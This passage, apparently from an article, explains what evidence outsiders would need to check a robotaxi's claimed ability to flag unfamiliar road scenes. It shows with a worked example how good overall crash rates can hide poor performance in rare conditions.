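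To assess a claim that a vehicle detects unfamiliar scenes, outsiders would need to know how many such scenes people found in a random sample of drives, what share of those scenes the vehicle had flagged, how many seconds before reaching the hazard it flagged them, and how often it raised a false alarm. The sample has to be random because an operator who reviews only drives with alarms will never find the scenes that the monitor missed.

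Overall crash statistics cannot replace these figures. Waymo says its vehicles cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. Both can be true even if the vehicles handle rare conditions badly. Suppose a robotaxi has half the human injury rate on 99.9% of its miles and twenty times the human rate on the remaining 0.1%. Its overall rate would be 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 20, or about 52% of the human rate.
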